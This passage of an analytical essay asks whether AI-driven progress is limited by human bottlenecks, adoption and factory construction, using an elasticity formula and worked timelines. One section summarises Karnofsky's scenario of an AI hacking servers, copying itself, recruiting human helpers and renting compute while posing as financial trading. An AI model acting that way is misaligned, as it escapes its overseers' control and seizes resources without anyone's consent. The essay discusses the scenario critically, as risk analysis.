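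The increase shrank at each later stage of the work. Developers started about 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the "weak-link" hypothesis, in which people become the bottleneck because they still have to do part of the job. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which output depends on two inputs. If A is the amount of AI effort, H is the amount of human effort and both have equal weight,

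output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative value of ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If A and H both start at 1 and A then grows without limit while H stays the same, the term with A approaches zero, and output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to a ρ of −3. The ceiling is then the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. This calculation assumes equal weights for illustration, so its closeness to the measured 30% is partly luck. But the formula shows how an enormous increase in code can lead to a small increase in finished software.

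This is strong evidence about current tools in ordinary companies but weaker evidence about future systems, because the bottleneck depends on which tasks still need a person. The study also covers only a few years, and companies often need time to reorganize their work around a new tool.

### Systems that need no adopters

Worms spread without anyone choosing to adopt them. The owners of the computers that Slammer infected did not evaluate it, pay for it or train their staff to use it. An AI system that found its own computers and carried out its own plans would likewise avoid the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

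Slow adoption might even make such a system more dangerous. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately use human-level AI on only a small share of the available computers. He describes this world with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, find human allies and earn money to rent more. From outside, this might look like a few people renting servers for financial trading.

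The scenario is consistent, but every step in it is harder than infecting a computer with Slammer. The system would need powerful processors, whose owners might notice the extra load, and bank accounts or helpers to pay for rented servers. It would also need to stay hidden long enough to grow, but the AI-driven worms of 2026 were slow and left many traces. Past worms show that software can spread without permission, but not that an AI system could build up money and influence without anyone's cooperation.

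A developer that uses its own AI for research has an easier path because the only adopter it needs is itself. Its staff may still be a bottleneck if they have to check the results. If AI could do the whole job, human effort would drop out of the formula above and something else would become the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the case that this would be computing power, which researchers need for experiments. With a ρ of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software only about 30-fold. The formula with equal weights gives a similar figure of 2^5, or 32.

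If the ceiling is 30 times the normal pace rather than 1.26 times, a developer could make a year's progress in 12 days. The adoption objection is therefore strong when a capability has to pass through many organizations, but much weaker when one organization can develop and use it internally. The developer would still have to use that progress to affect everyone else.

### A timeline for a digital aim

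Two examples show how much of the total time copying saves. In the first, a state wants to disable most of the office computers in a rival country. The times come from EternalBlue and NotPetya, except the spread time, which is deliberately assumed to be long.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Find the flaw and write the exploit | 350 days |
| Build the worm and prepare its release | 180 days |
| Spread | 1 day |
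| Destroy the data | 1 hour |
| **Total until the effect** | **about 531 days** |

Development takes up more than 99% of the total time, so a worm that spread in ten minutes would save a day at most. If AI made development ten times as fast, the total would fall to 54 days, and development would still account for 98% of it. Spread would take as long as development only if the attacker could finish development in a single day.

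For this kind of aim, faster development matters much more than faster spread. An attacker can do the development in secret, so the victim may see only the last day. But the attacker risks losing the exploit at any time during those months if the vendor finds and patches the same flaw.

The effect does not last long either. If the victims recovered as quickly as Maersk, the attacker would have less than two weeks to win the contest by some other means.

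Using AI to improve AI is a digital aim that would have a longer-lasting effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that such progress could be especially fast because it would not have to wait for manufacturing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a case in which software improvements worth about six years of recent progress turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million that are more capable and think about four times as fast. Research would again take nearly all the time, since the developer could start running each improved version soon after finishing it.

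### A timeline with a factory in it

In the second example, a company wants a large fleet of newly designed robots. AI does the design work, and people and machines do the rest. These times are assumptions, chosen to be fairly short for a large industrial project.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Design the robot on computers | 30 days |
| Copy the software to every machine that needs it | 1 day |
| Build and test prototypes | 180 days |
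| Build and equip the factory | 540 days |
| Produce the fleet | 180 days |
| **Total** | **931 days** |

The total is about two and a half years, somewhat less than the Manhattan Project took. The three physical stages take up 97% of that time, and building the factory takes 58%. The company would save only 27 days if AI did the design ten times as fast, but 450 days if all three physical stages took half as long.

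AI might well shorten those stages. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that slow experiments, laboratory equipment and pilot plants would hold back technological progress. But it argues that AI could replace some experiments with simulations, get more out of existing data and plan the remaining experiments much better. It concludes that a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years is more likely than not. It also predicts that industry would accelerate gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots.

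The company could cut the total to 391 days by taking over existing factories, which would remove the 540 days of construction. It could also start building before the design was ready, as the United States did at Oak Ridge, at the risk of wasting the money. Even if every stage, including construction, went ten times as fast, the project would take about three months, while copying the software would take a few hours at most.

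Building a factory is also much harder to hide than writing a program. A rival six months behind in software could finish its own design about a year and a half before the leader's factory opened.
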